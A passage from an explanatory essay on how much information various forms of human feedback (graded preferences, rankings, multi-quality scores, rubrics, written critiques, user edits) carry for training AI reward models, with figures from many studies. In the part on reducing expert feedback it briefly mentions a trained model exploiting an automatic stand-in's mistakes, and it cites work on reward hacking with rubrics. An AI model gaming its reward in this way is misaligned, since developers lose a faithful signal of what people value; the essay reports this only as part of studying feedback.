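and likewise for B, with a tie taking up the remainder. The constant λ is at least 1 and sets how readily people declare a tie. If λ is 2, they do so a third of the time for equal outputs and 15% of the time when the gap is 2. A tie is therefore evidence that the outputs are close, though Liu and colleagues consider this model needlessly complicated for training reward models.

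Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" can add information to a plain choice. If the gaps between outputs and the raters' errors are both Gaussian, and raters agree on the better output 73% of the time, then their impressions of the gap correlate at 0.66 and a plain choice carries 0.40 bits about the gap. An answer on an unlimited scale, with the same errors, would carry 0.78 bits by the formula from the previous section. Recording the strength of a preference could therefore almost double the information, if raters report it as accurately as they perceive it.

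Developers often collect these grades and then discard them. Liu and colleagues cite Llama 3, a language model whose developers at Meta recorded four strengths of preference, then merged the top two for training and discarded the comparisons with weaker preferences. To test what grades could add, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on the same pairs with different labels. On a benchmark of unfamiliar comparisons, a small Llama model was right 77% of the time after training on plain choices, 80% with ties added and 81% with five grades. But another reward model had generated all the labels, so each grade reflected the gap between the two outputs more faithfully than a person's answer might.

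Xu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that with enough comparisons, a ranking that counts wins is more accurate than one that adds up the stated strengths of preference. But their model assumes that once we know which output people prefer, the strength they state is unrelated to the size of the gap between the outputs. Under that assumption the stated strengths contribute only noise, so adding them up can only make the ranking less accurate. A method that weighted each stated strength by how informative it is would never do worse for having them.

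Limited evidence suggests that people repeat their choice more often when they grade the preference as strong. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one answer much better preferred it again 74% of the time (46 repeats), compared with 59% for slight preferences (29 repeats). With so few repeats, this difference could still be due to chance. If these rates are accurate, recording grades would raise the information about which answer is better only from about 0.26 bits to 0.28, so most of the benefit of grades would have to come from information about how much better that answer is.

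*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports an agreement of 0.89 over 40,476 graded comparisons. This agreement statistic penalises large disagreements most, so it isn't comparable with the percentages above.

### Rankings

A rater can also rank several outputs. There are k! ways to order k outputs, so a ranking carries at most log₂ k! bits, which is 4.6 bits for four outputs and 18.5 for nine. Ranking nine outputs settles 36 pairs but carries fewer than 36 bits, because some comparisons follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, a consistent ranking has to put A above C.

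Mistakes also affect more than one pair, because a rater who overestimates an output will place it too high against several others. Separate comparisons on different occasions would give the rater a fresh chance to judge each pair. Someone who trains a reward model on all 36 pairs as if they were independent will therefore overestimate the amount of evidence. Even a perfect ranking gives only the order of the outputs and not the distances between them, which for some purposes is provably not enough.

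Sorting outputs takes fewer pairwise questions when each question is chosen based on the earlier answers than when every pair is compared. Nineteen such questions are enough to sort nine outputs if the answers contain no errors. With errors, some questions need repeating, which makes the reduction smaller.

### Which pairs to show

Choosing questions well also helps when nobody needs a full ranking. The best questions are still those that the rater can answer easily but whose answers the learner can't predict. If the learner is already 90% sure which output is better, a rater who is right 84% of the time provides 0.14 bits, compared with 0.36 if the learner had no idea.

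Some pairs are also easier to judge than others. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person, and about 65% when comparing two varied summaries from the same trained model. These rates correspond to 0.49 and 0.23 bits per choice, respectively. A learner that selects pairs only for unpredictable answers will tend to choose the second kind, even when the answers are unpredictable mainly because raters are guessing. Researchers who discussed the comparisons agreed about 95% of the time, but their judgments were no longer independent, so the conversion to bits doesn't apply.

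Close pairs are still useful. Many choices between two similar outputs will show that they are similar, and under Bradley-Terry each choice measures the gap most precisely when raters split evenly. Xing shows that low attention reduces this precision too, again by the square of β. If raters split evenly because they overlook a flaw, asking more raters the same question helps very little. Pointing out the relevant passage or giving them a tool to check it could help far more.

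Experiments on choosing pairs have had mixed results. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested five learning methods, each with random pairs and with pairs selected for their expected information. Selection clearly helped three of the methods and made no significant difference to the other two. The methods differ in how they estimate the learner's uncertainty, and a bad estimate leads to badly chosen pairs.

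*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from selecting pairs rather than choosing them at random when training language models of up to 7 billion parameters, and selection made each round of training take about 20 times as long. The paper argues that random pairs are already informative because a model's own outputs are varied. AI judges supplied all the preferences, so the experiment doesn't measure how people's errors change with the choice of pairs. The method tested picks the prompts on which the model is least certain, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The model already confidently predicts which output in those pairs is better, so the experiment provides little evidence about asking questions whose answers are hard to predict.

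## Rating several qualities at once

A rater may have several reasons for preferring one of two outputs, but the choice doesn't reveal them. Raters can instead judge an output's qualities separately and report, for instance, that it is accurate but hard to follow. This multi-attribute feedback should carry more information, and the experiments that Miller reviewed in 1956 indicate roughly how much more.

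### Many rough judgments

People can distinguish far more things than the limit of about 2.5 bits for a single quality would allow. Pombo and Pelli cite estimates that adults can distinguish 10,000 images and that students can distinguish about 17,000 words, which would take 13 to 14 bits. Images differ from one another in many qualities at once, and so do words. Miller found that each added quality raises the total number of bits, but by less than that quality would contribute on its own.

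| Qualities judged together | Sum of the separate capacities | Measured total |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical position of a dot in a square | 6.5 bits | 4.6 bits |
| Pitch and loudness | 4.8 bits | 3.1 bits |
| Saltiness and sweetness | 3.8 bits | 2.3 bits |

Pollack and his colleague Ficks tested the most qualities at once. They built tones that varied in frequency, intensity, duration, location, how often the sound was interrupted and how much of the time it was on. Each quality could take five values, which made 15,625 different tones, and listeners rated all six qualities. Perfect ratings would have carried 13.9 bits. The listeners' ratings carried 7.2 bits, enough to identify about 150 tones without error.

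That is an average of 1.2 bits per quality, roughly half of what people transmit when only pitch or loudness varies. The dot's position showed the same drop, with each direction carrying about 2.3 bits instead of 3.25. People who judge more things at once judge each of them less accurately. Miller speculated that evolution had favoured animals that knew a little about many things over animals that knew a lot about a few.

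A fine scale is wasted on judgments that will be rough anyway. When Pollack and Ficks used eight qualities with two values each, listeners transmitted 6.9 of the possible 8 bits. These eight yes-or-no judgments carried almost as much information as six judgments on five levels each.

### When the qualities go together

The experimenters made their qualities vary independently. The qualities of written answers tend to go together, since an answer with a serious factual error is usually less useful as well. To see what this does to the total, suppose a rater scores k qualities, and both the true levels and the rater's errors are Gaussian. Let s be the signal-to-noise ratio of each score (the variance of the true levels divided by the variance of the errors), and let r be the correlation between the true levels of any two qualities. If the errors are independent, the scores together carry

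I = ½ log₂(1 + s(1 + (k − 1)r)) + ((k − 1)/2) log₂(1 + s(1 − r)) bits.

The two terms come from converting the scores, with no loss of information, into their average and k − 1 independent contrasts, such as accuracy minus clarity. The average has a signal-to-noise ratio of s(1 + (k − 1)r), because averaging keeps what the true levels share and partly cancels the errors. Each contrast has a ratio of s(1 − r), because subtracting one score from another removes what the two qualities share.

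With s = 1, a single score carries 0.5 bits, about the same as the ratings of overall quality in the earlier section. Five scores carry 2.5 bits if the qualities are unrelated, 2.2 if r is 0.5 and 1.7 if r is 0.8. At r = 1 the rater is scoring the same thing five times, and the total is 1.3 bits. If rating five qualities divided the rater's attention, these figures would be lower. Halving s, for example, would reduce the total to 1.5 bits for unrelated qualities and 1.1 at r = 0.8, which is still more than twice the 0.5 bits from a single score.

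### The halo effect

A rater's errors on different qualities are often related. A person who likes an answer's fluent style may mark it up for accuracy without checking the facts. Psychologists call this the halo effect, an idea that goes back to Edward Thorndike in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes Nisbett and Wilson's definition of it as "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". The effect can make scores correlate even when the qualities don't, and an analyst can easily mistake that correlation for a real relationship between the qualities.

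Suppose a rater scores five unrelated qualities with s = 1, and all five scores also contain a shared error, or halo, as large as the independent error in each. The scores carry 2.1 bits, but an analyst who mistakes the shared error for a real common quality would calculate 3.4. Asking the same rater again may not expose the mistake, because the rater can form the same first impression again. The shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the differences between scores keep all their information, while the information in the average drops from 0.5 bits to 0.11. A developer who averages the five scores keeps only those 0.11 bits and discards the differences, which the halo did not affect.

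A halo can also do the reverse. If the rater has an accurate overall impression but pulls every score halfway toward it, the average still carries 0.5 bits, but the contrasts between scores shrink and the total falls from 2.5 bits to 1.1.

The direct way to detect a halo is to change one quality and see whether the ratings of another change. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* tests language models this way, describing an unrelated quality of the same thing in good or bad terms before asking for the rating. Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) asked models that can read images to choose between a good and a bad trait, such as trustworthy and untrustworthy, for people in photographs. Beautifying the photographs significantly changed the choices in 93% of the scenarios, nearly always in favour of the good trait.

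### What separate scores add for AI outputs

The best-known datasets that rate language models' answers on several qualities come from the chip company Nvidia. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 annotators score 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last four scores together explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explained 72.7%, because its correlation with helpfulness was 0.8525, so the other three added only 0.3 percentage points.

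The table gives the corresponding figures for *HelpSteer2*, with agreement between annotators converted to bits as before.

| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement before filtering | Bits per rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Correctness | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

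If the five scores were independent, they would carry 1.6 bits in total. Since the helpfulness score largely repeats the correctness score, the actual total is probably between 1.2 and 1.4 bits, about three times what helpfulness carries alone. Coherence contributes little because most answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.6 out of 4. Complexity and verbosity add the most new information, but they barely affected how helpful the annotators found an answer.

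The annotators' errors also seem to be shared between the two scores. After filtering, agreement was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, which implies a reliability of about 0.92 for the average of three annotators. If errors in the two scores were independent, the averages couldn't correlate at more than 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. They correlate at 0.943. Filtering probably inflated the agreement, in which case the true maximum is lower than 0.92. The shared errors needn't be a halo effect in the strict sense, because an annotator who overlooks a factual error will score both qualities too high, which has the same effect on the information the scores carry.

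Extra scores that mostly repeat one another or describe side issues should do little to help a reward model pick the better answer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by training one reward model on all five scores and another on helpfulness alone. The first picked the better answer 92.4% of the time on a standard benchmark, and the second 93.0%. *HelpSteer2* argues that a model that has to predict verbosity separately may be less likely to confuse length with quality, which this test doesn't really address. For the later *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators instead gave a graded preference with one or two sentences of explanation.

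### Marking the passage

Raters can also mark where in an answer the problem is. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers mark passages that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and passages with wrong or unverifiable facts. The workers also noted whether the answer as a whole left out information. Workers rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, so the researchers converted the marks into a yes or no for each clause when rating relevance, and for each sentence when rating facts.

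An answer with four sentences of two clauses each can therefore receive 12 yes-or-no marks, which carry up to 12 bits. The same workers also ranked sets of four answers, which took about as long. There are 75 ways to rank four answers if ties are allowed, so each ranking carries at most 6.2 bits. These figures are only upper limits, but the workers also agreed more about the specific errors than about which answer was better.

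A reward model trained on the overall preferences predicted the workers' choices only 57.2% of the time, while one trained to judge which answer was more complete was right 70.9% of the time. If both outcomes are equally likely, those accuracies correspond to 0.015 and 0.13 bits per comparison. The second task was easier partly because the researchers derived its comparisons from the missing information that workers had marked.

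Wu and colleagues then trained language models on both kinds of feedback. In 200 comparisons, people found the answers from passage-level training more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They rated those answers better overall in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Knowing where a problem occurs helps even without new human judgments. In another experiment, the same automatic toxicity detector scored a model's text either once at the end or after every sentence. Scoring every sentence lowered the average toxicity of the worst outputs from 0.130 to 0.081, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single score at the end doesn't identify which sentence was toxic.

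### Checklists and rubrics

Much recent work breaks quality down into yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt, a format that suits people's rough judgments of many things. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts the criteria into essential, important and optional ones, plus pitfalls to avoid, and gives each a weight w. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the answers become one reward. With g = 1 if a criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't,

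R = [Σ(w > 0) w g + Σ(w < 0) |w| (1 − g)] / Σ |w|.

An answer earns points for each good property it has and each bad one it avoids. Suppose the weights are 5 for an essential fact, 3 for an important step, 1 for brevity and −3 for a common mistake. An answer that skips the step but gets everything else right scores 9/12. An answer that has all three good properties but makes the mistake also scores 9/12, so the two get the same reward.

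*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which the reward is the share of checklist items that an answer satisfies. Suppose a list has ten items, each satisfied independently 70% of the time. A reward only for satisfying all ten would have an entropy of 0.2 bits, because almost every answer would fail. The share of items satisfied has 2.6 bits, and the ten separate verdicts have 8.8. The paper warns that partial credit relies on verdicts that may each be wrong, and that it rewards incomplete answers.

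Most of these verdicts come from a language model, and *Rubrics as Rewards* also instructs a model to write the criteria from a reference answer. The 8.8 bits then describe the output rather than anyone's values. Any information the rubric adds about people's values has to come from whoever chose the criteria, the weights or the reference answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, covers some systems where experts write the criteria and others that extract them from web pages. It reports that combining rubrics with automatic checks of correct answers worked better than using either alone.

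In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) stayed closer to human judgment. They had a language model turn annotators' written comments into 1.2 million yes-or-no statements, such as "code readability: no". They kept only the 100,000 or so for which the other annotators of the same answer had made a similar point. They avoided finer grades because annotators would disagree about where "concise" ends and "very concise" begins.

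A reward model trained on these statements was right 83.6% of the time on one benchmark and 76.3% on another. A Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences between the same answers scored 78.5% and 68.9%. Part of the gain came from telling the new model which quality mattered for each type of question. When the researchers told it to look only for accuracy on every question, it scored 81.9% and 70.9%, reducing its advantage to 3.4 and 2.0 points. A language model trained with the new method also had a higher win rate on a test of hard prompts than one trained with the Bradley-Terry model, 55.6% against 47.5%.

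The same work also shows how closely good qualities go together. When people agreed that only one answer in a pair had a particular quality, such as clarity or freedom from repetition, the Bradley-Terry model ranked that answer higher 89.5% of the time, even though its input didn't specify the quality. The figure for the model trained on the statements was 91.6%.

### Merging the scores

Training usually needs a single number, so developers merge the scores at some point. In the example with five equally reliable scores, the plain average keeps 0.5 of the 2.5 bits when the qualities are unrelated, and 1.2 of the 1.7 when they correlate at 0.8. The rest was in the contrasts, and whether it matters depends on the weights. If a rater's values are a weighted sum of the five qualities, the developer knows the weights, and all that anyone wants to know is the total, then the contrasts are irrelevant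 and merging loses nothing of use. (The merging rule may have to give noisier scores less influence than their weights suggest.)

*HelpSteer2* computes its reward as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. The developers picked these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on a benchmark, so the weights reflect the preferences of the people who built the benchmark. An answer's helpfulness and correctness are so closely related that shifting weight from one to the other would change the reward little, and choices between answers would reveal little about how much someone cares about each quality.

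The weights matter more when qualities conflict. Wu and colleagues doubled the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 and kept the other two weights the same. The model's answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that the reward model judged free of factual errors fell from 86% to 76%. A developer who had stored only the combined scores from the first set of weights could not have calculated the scores under the second.

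People with different values will want to weight qualities differently, even if they see the same qualities in an answer. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had seven people compare 21 pairs of answers, chosen because AI judges disagreed about them. The seven agreed on the better answer only 57.6% of the time, but on which answer had more of a given quality 92.8% of the time. These rates convert to 0.11 and 0.77 bits per judgment. The sample is small, and the gap is probably narrower in ordinary feedback because these pairs are unusually contentious. The AI judges showed a similar gap overall, but when two of them preferred different answers, they agreed about factual accuracy only 64% of the time.

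The 0.77 bits are mainly about the answers, because a judgment that everyone makes alike can't show how one person's value function differs from another's. Those differences can appear in the overall choice, which shows which quality a person put first when the qualities conflicted. Separate scores make that choice easier to interpret.

Cao and colleagues tested this on 21 AI judges. They kept each judge's verdicts on 87 qualities and used a set of reference preferences to learn only how to weight those verdicts. Average agreement with the preferences rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, or from about 0.08 to 0.14 bits per verdict. With 256 labels from each data source, learning weights beat retraining the judge on all four models they tried, but retraining did better on three of them when all the labels were used. Breaking a judgment into known qualities therefore seems to help most when labels are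 scarce, and a weighted sum eventually becomes too simple as labels are added.

Weighting the ratings also can't capture a quality that nobody listed. In *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark for answers tailored to a particular person, a reward model's scores on the five *HelpSteer2* qualities correlated little with which answer counted as better personalised. A rater who cares about something missing from the form can express it only through an overall score or in their own words.

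## What written and spoken feedback adds

Raters who write or speak freely can report a fault that the form doesn't list, such as a warning hidden in the last paragraph. Their words also carry many more bits than a score or a choice. Most of those bits have nothing to do with what the rater values, so we need to estimate the information about values separately from the total information in the words.

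### Information in the words

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) estimates the entropy of English from a person's guesses. The participant guessed each character of a passage, which could be any of 26 letters or a space, until they were right. With the previous 100 characters in view, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. A twin who always made the same guesses could rebuild the passage from the number of guesses each character took, so those numbers contain all the information in the text. Most of the numbers are ones, so their entropy is low. Shannon calculated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, compared with 4.8 if all 27 characters were equally likely.

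English words average 4.5 letters, or 5.5 characters with the space. A 20-word comment therefore contains about 66 to 143 bits.

Speech conveys information at nearly the same rate, about 39 bits per second, in all 17 languages that Coupé and colleagues compared in a 2019 study, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a statement from the French research organisation CNRS. A syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language, but languages with less information per syllable are spoken faster. The overall rate is several times the roughly 10 bits per second that some researchers estimate for human action in general. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* reports that people transmit much less when speaking a second language, because they speak more slowly and pack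 less information into each syllable.

At 150 words per minute, the 20-word comment takes eight seconds to say and would carry 312 bits. This is more than twice Shannon's upper figure for the same words, because the speech estimate accounts for very little context, while Shannon's participant could use the meaning of the whole passage. Both figures are upper bounds on what a comment reveals about values.

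### Information about values

To measure what a remark reveals about a rater's value function, count the value functions that were plausible before it and those that are still plausible afterward. If all of them are equally likely, the remark carries

I = log₂(N_before / N_after) bits.

Suppose a rater ranks eleven considerations, such as safety, accuracy, privacy and cost, in strict order of priority, and the learner considers all of the roughly 40 million possible orders equally likely. The rater then writes "Safety first, then accuracy, then privacy". Only one order in 990 (11 × 10 × 9) fits this sentence, so the sentence carries 9.95 bits. At the InstructGPT labellers' 0.36 bits per choice, it would take at least 28 choices to convey as much.

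The sentence has 39 characters, so by Shannon's figures it contains about 23 to 51 bits. More than half of that concerns the wording, because the rater could have expressed the same priorities in many other ways. A longer sentence can also carry less information about priorities. "Safety matters more than accuracy, and accuracy matters more than privacy" rules out only five of every six possible orders, which amounts to 2.6 bits, because it doesn't specify where the three rank among the other eight.

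Ambiguity reduces these figures. If "safety" could equally well mean the user's safety or other people's, and the list treats these as separate considerations, twice as many orders fit and the remark carries one bit less. If "accuracy" is ambiguous in the same way, the remark loses another bit, leaving about 8. The remark may also have nothing to do with the rater's real priorities. If the chance of that is one in ten, a learner that allows for it gets 8.5 bits from the unambiguous version, or 6.1 bits if the chance is three in ten. A learner that takes every remark literally will sometimes rule out the correct order.

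Predictable remarks, like predictable choices, carry very little information. If 99% of the plausible value functions would lead someone to write "be accurate", that remark provides about 0.01 bits. One striking remark is therefore weak evidence of how much raters' comments usually convey.

Some differences in value are lost when people put their judgments into words. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, calls this loss semantic compression. If people describe two outputs of different value in the same words, a learner that relies only on those words must misjudge at least one of them by at least half the difference in value. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how often people's words leave out a distinction that matters.

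### Why a remark generalises

Suppose two answers differ in five qualities and the rater cares about only one, which is equally likely to be any of the five. The rater picks the answer that is better on three of them. This choice leaves three candidates and carries 0.74 bits. If the rater adds "because it cites its sources", only one candidate remains and the total rises to 2.3 bits. The learner can then predict the rater's choice between any two answers that differ in citing sources, whatever their subject.

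The structure of language makes it easy to single out a quality like this. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, simulated codes that limit how much information the earlier part of a message carries about the later part. These codes split messages into roughly independent features and expressed each one separately, much as words and phrases do. This information is also low in real languages. A choice instead combines the effects of all the features in a single answer.

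People make their remarks more or less general depending on what the listener will need. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) had 99 people act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value depended on its colour and its pattern. For each of 28 tourists, the guide chose either one of nine instructions, such as to take the spotted red mushroom, or one of 16 descriptions, such as that spots are worth one point. A choice among these 25 remarks carries at most 4.6 bits. Taken literally, a description gives the value of one of six features. Each value has five possible levels, so the description carries 2.3 bits about what mushrooms are worth. An instruction taken literally carries none, because it only specifies which mushroom to take.

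People preferred instructions when the tourist would visit only the patch that the guide could see, and descriptions when the tourist would also visit one or three unknown patches. Developers might therefore get more general remarks from raters by telling them that their comments will shape the answers to other questions. A program that took the remarks literally earned an average of 0.79 points in later patches, and one that also considered why a guide would pick that remark for that patch earned 0.94. A program with perfect knowledge would have earned 1.75.

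### Inferring preferences from what people write

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, let people use their own words. They paired workers in a flight-booking game, with one player in each pair acting as the customer. They gave the customer preferences about eight features of flights, such as the airline, the price and the number of stops. Each preference had five possible strengths, which makes 390,625 combinations, or 18.6 bits. The customer saw three flights and described the one they wanted, and the other player tried to book it. The customer kept the same preferences across several sets of flights.

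Lin and colleagues then tested how well a model could infer the preferences from the customers' remarks. On new sets of three flights, the model picked the best one 59.1% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A model given only two exact preferences would have been right 51.5% of the time, and one given three, 60.2%. The remarks were therefore about as useful as nearly three exact preferences, or between 6 and 7 bits at 2.3 bits per preference. This is probably too high for ordinary conversation, because the test used only the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, and because customers tended to mention their strongest preferences, which help more in picking a flight than the random ones in the comparison.

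A remark such as "I'd like the JetBlue flight" identifies a flight and suggests why the customer wants it. When the model used remarks only to identify the flight, its accuracy fell to 52.8%, or about 5 bits by the same conversion. Naming the reason therefore added nearly 2 bits to the bare choice. The true benefit may be smaller, because the model identified the right flight from the remark only 74% of the time, and a click would have shown the choice more reliably.

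The advantage of the stated reasons also shrank as the game went on. Customers kept mentioning the same few features, while each new choice provided some information about all eight. Even people who tried to list all their preferences didn't make clear how they would trade one off against another. Choices are better suited to showing these trade-offs, because it is hard to say exactly how much more you would pay to avoid a stop.

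### What the listener already understands

How much a listener learns from feedback depends on what they already know, so one listener can learn a great deal from a remark that adds almost nothing for another. Similarly, Shannon's imaginary twin can rebuild a passage from a list of numbers because the twin already knows what the guesser knows.

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 104 pairs of people played a game. The learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, and after each of ten rounds a teacher who knew the shapes' values could write the learner any message. There were 36 possible ways to assign these values, so the messages could convey at most 5.2 bits about them. The researchers then recruited new teachers to train computer programs. A program that took the messages literally earned 34.7% of the highest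 possible score, averaged over the ten rounds. A second program also treated anything a teacher mentioned as good, unless the teacher said otherwise, and anything left out as unimportant. It earned 42.8%, close to the 44.3% earned by the human learners, who could also see their scores.

The second program also learned more from some kinds of remark than from others. On new levels, it earned 58.2% when trained only on descriptions of what was valuable, 50.4% when trained only on praise and criticism, and 31.7% when trained only on advice about where the robot should have gone. Praise depends heavily on context, because "good job" is informative only if the listener knows what it just did.

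Teachers also need to know what the learner can see. In *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), some teachers in a similar game could see the values of the objects but not the colours and shapes that the learner saw. They wrote messages such as "top left corner is the best", which were no help once the objects had moved. Their learners averaged 59 points, the same as people who had no teacher. When teachers could see the colours and shapes, their learners averaged 100. Learners whose teachers demonstrated good play instead of writing did about equally well either way, averaging 98 and 105.

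Language models' ability to follow written feedback used to limit how much a developer could get from it. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) asked versions of GPT-3 to remove up to three specific offensive words from a sentence. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, the next largest 8.2%, and the two smallest less than 2%. Models have improved a lot since then, so a developer can now get far more out of the same comment.

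### Training on people's critiques

Scheurer and colleagues also collected written critiques, hiring annotators to describe the most important shortcoming of each of 5,000 language-model summaries of Reddit posts. A model then used each critique to write five revisions of the summary, and picked the one that seemed to follow the critique best. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 to produce the chosen revisions from the posts alone.

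People preferred the critique-trained model's summaries to ones written by the annotators 31.3% of the time. The figure was 28.9% for a model trained on the annotators' own summaries and 27.3% for one trained on the unrevised summaries. The same annotators had also made 5,000 pairwise choices, which were used to train a reward model. When the reward model picked the best of 64 summaries from an existing model, the results were better than those of any of the three trained models. But it had to make this selection for every new summary, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of feedback carried more information. Using the reward model to pick from the critique-trained model's summaries raised the figure to 50.8%, so the critiques and the choices evidently contained different information.

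The researchers also checked how much the critiques had contributed to the revisions.

| How the model revised the summary | Preferred to the original | Fixed the main fault in the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With the critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With the critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Simply asking for a revision produced much of the improvement. The critique had a larger effect on whether the model fixed the fault the annotator cared about, but the model still failed to fix it more than 40% of the time. People who wrote a summary from scratch avoided that fault 74% of the time without seeing the critique.

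Results also depend on who writes the critiques. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), an earlier study by the same group, used only 100 critiques and reported summaries about as good as human ones, with a win rate of 51%. With 100 critiques from the hired annotators, the later study got worse results than an existing model gave without them. Scheurer and colleagues point out that in 2022 the researchers wrote the critiques themselves and often spelled out what the new summary should include. Such critiques carry more bits, but many of those bits are about the right summary for one post and have little bearing on other posts. The 2022 study also compared its summaries with weaker human ones.

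### Edits

People who use a writing or coding assistant often correct its output instead of commenting on it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) examines how to train models on records of these corrections, which contain the request, the response and any changes the user made. Users make the changes for their own purposes, so developers do not have to ask for feedback. A developer can treat the edited version as an example to imitate or as preferable to the original, and can use the number of changes as a rough score.

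Replacing one word in a 200-word response can carry about 13 bits. The choice of which word to replace carries up to 7.6 bits, and the new word adds about 5.5 if we take Shannon's estimate for English as roughly one bit per character. A learner that records only that the user preferred the new version keeps at most 1 of those 13 bits.

But an edit, like a choice, leaves the reason unstated. Someone who changes "cheap" to "affordable" may care about politeness in general or know that one client dislikes the word. Unedited passages are ambiguous too, because the editor may have approved of them or never read them. Edits also carry fewer bits about what the trained model's users want if those users want different things from the editors.

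### Critiques from models

Many recent methods learn from text as well as scores, but a model or software tool often writes the text. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes systems that revise their answers using their own criticism, others that train a separate critic, and newer ones that combine critiques with scores during reinforcement learning. These methods show how much a learner can get from text, but they measure human judgment only if people write the critiques.

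Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared critiques directly with scores in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. A language model with 8 billion parameters attempted a problem, a model with 235 billion wrote a critique, and the smaller model tried again. The smaller model then learned either to give the improved answer from the original question alone, without the critique, or to predict the critique.

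On a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, training on scores alone brought the smaller model's accuracy to 37%, while the two methods that used critiques brought it to 80% and 88%. On another set of puzzles, the untrained model was right only once in a thousand attempts. At that rate, a verdict of right or wrong has an entropy of 0.011 bits, while a critique can identify a different mistake each time. Scores alone raised accuracy on these puzzles to 12.5%, and the critique methods raised it to about 98%. Critiques helped much less on competition mathematics, where accuracy on one benchmark was 53% with scores and 55% and 57% with the critique methods.

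To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a sentence that said only whether the previous answer was correct. Performance dropped, so a second attempt alone doesn't account for the gains. But the critic was about 30 times the size of the learner, and its critiques could supply logic that the learner lacked. These bits are about the right answer to a puzzle, not about anyone's values. The methods also improved scores for creative writing, but there too the critic was a model, and so were the judges.

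Song and colleagues also tested Feedback Descent, a 2025 method that improves text through critiques and comparisons without changing the model. It barely helped with the puzzles, but it beat training on scores on one of the two writing benchmarks, scoring 8.25 out of 10 against 6.83.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) presents a method for reducing the expert feedback that training requires. The method trains a model against an automatic stand-in for the expert, stops when the model starts to exploit the stand-in's mistakes, and collects new expert feedback to update the stand-in. For creative writing, one version achieved the full improvement with a third as many expert samples, and 80% of it with as little as a twentieth. Each sample therefore contributes more to training, but the savings don't measure how many bits a person's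 comment contains, because part of the saving comes from information about good writing that the stand-in already had.

### Reasons that are wrong, missing or misread

People don't always know why they prefer something. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had played a part. A rater might likewise prefer an answer because it is longer and sincerely explain that it was more accurate.

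The experiments with flights, robots and mushrooms can't show how common this is, because the researchers assigned the preferences and people only had to report them. The experiments do provide some evidence that people are honest about preferences they know, since the mushroom guides regularly chose a true description even when an exaggerated one would have earned the tourist more.

Developers can test the reasons people give about their own values against their later choices. If a rater says that accuracy comes first but keeps choosing longer, less accurate answers, there is good reason for the learner to give the explanation less weight. This test only works if developers keep collecting choices alongside the comments.

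Omissions are harder to detect. In *Show or Tell?*, every object with a positive value was a circle, but teachers who wrote messages left out this simpler rule and wrote most about the best combination of colour and shape. Their learners valued that combination correctly, but favoured circles in general less than learners who had watched a demonstration did.

Assuming that anything unmentioned was unimportant helped the program in the robot game, where teachers had every reason to mention whatever affected the score. With real values, this assumption can be dangerous. A rater who writes "too long" about a medical answer takes it for granted that the dosage must stay correct. A language model may well know this already, but then the information comes from its earlier training, not from the remark. Asking people for general rules in advance, as developers do when they write a specification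 for a whole model, can reveal some of what they take for granted.

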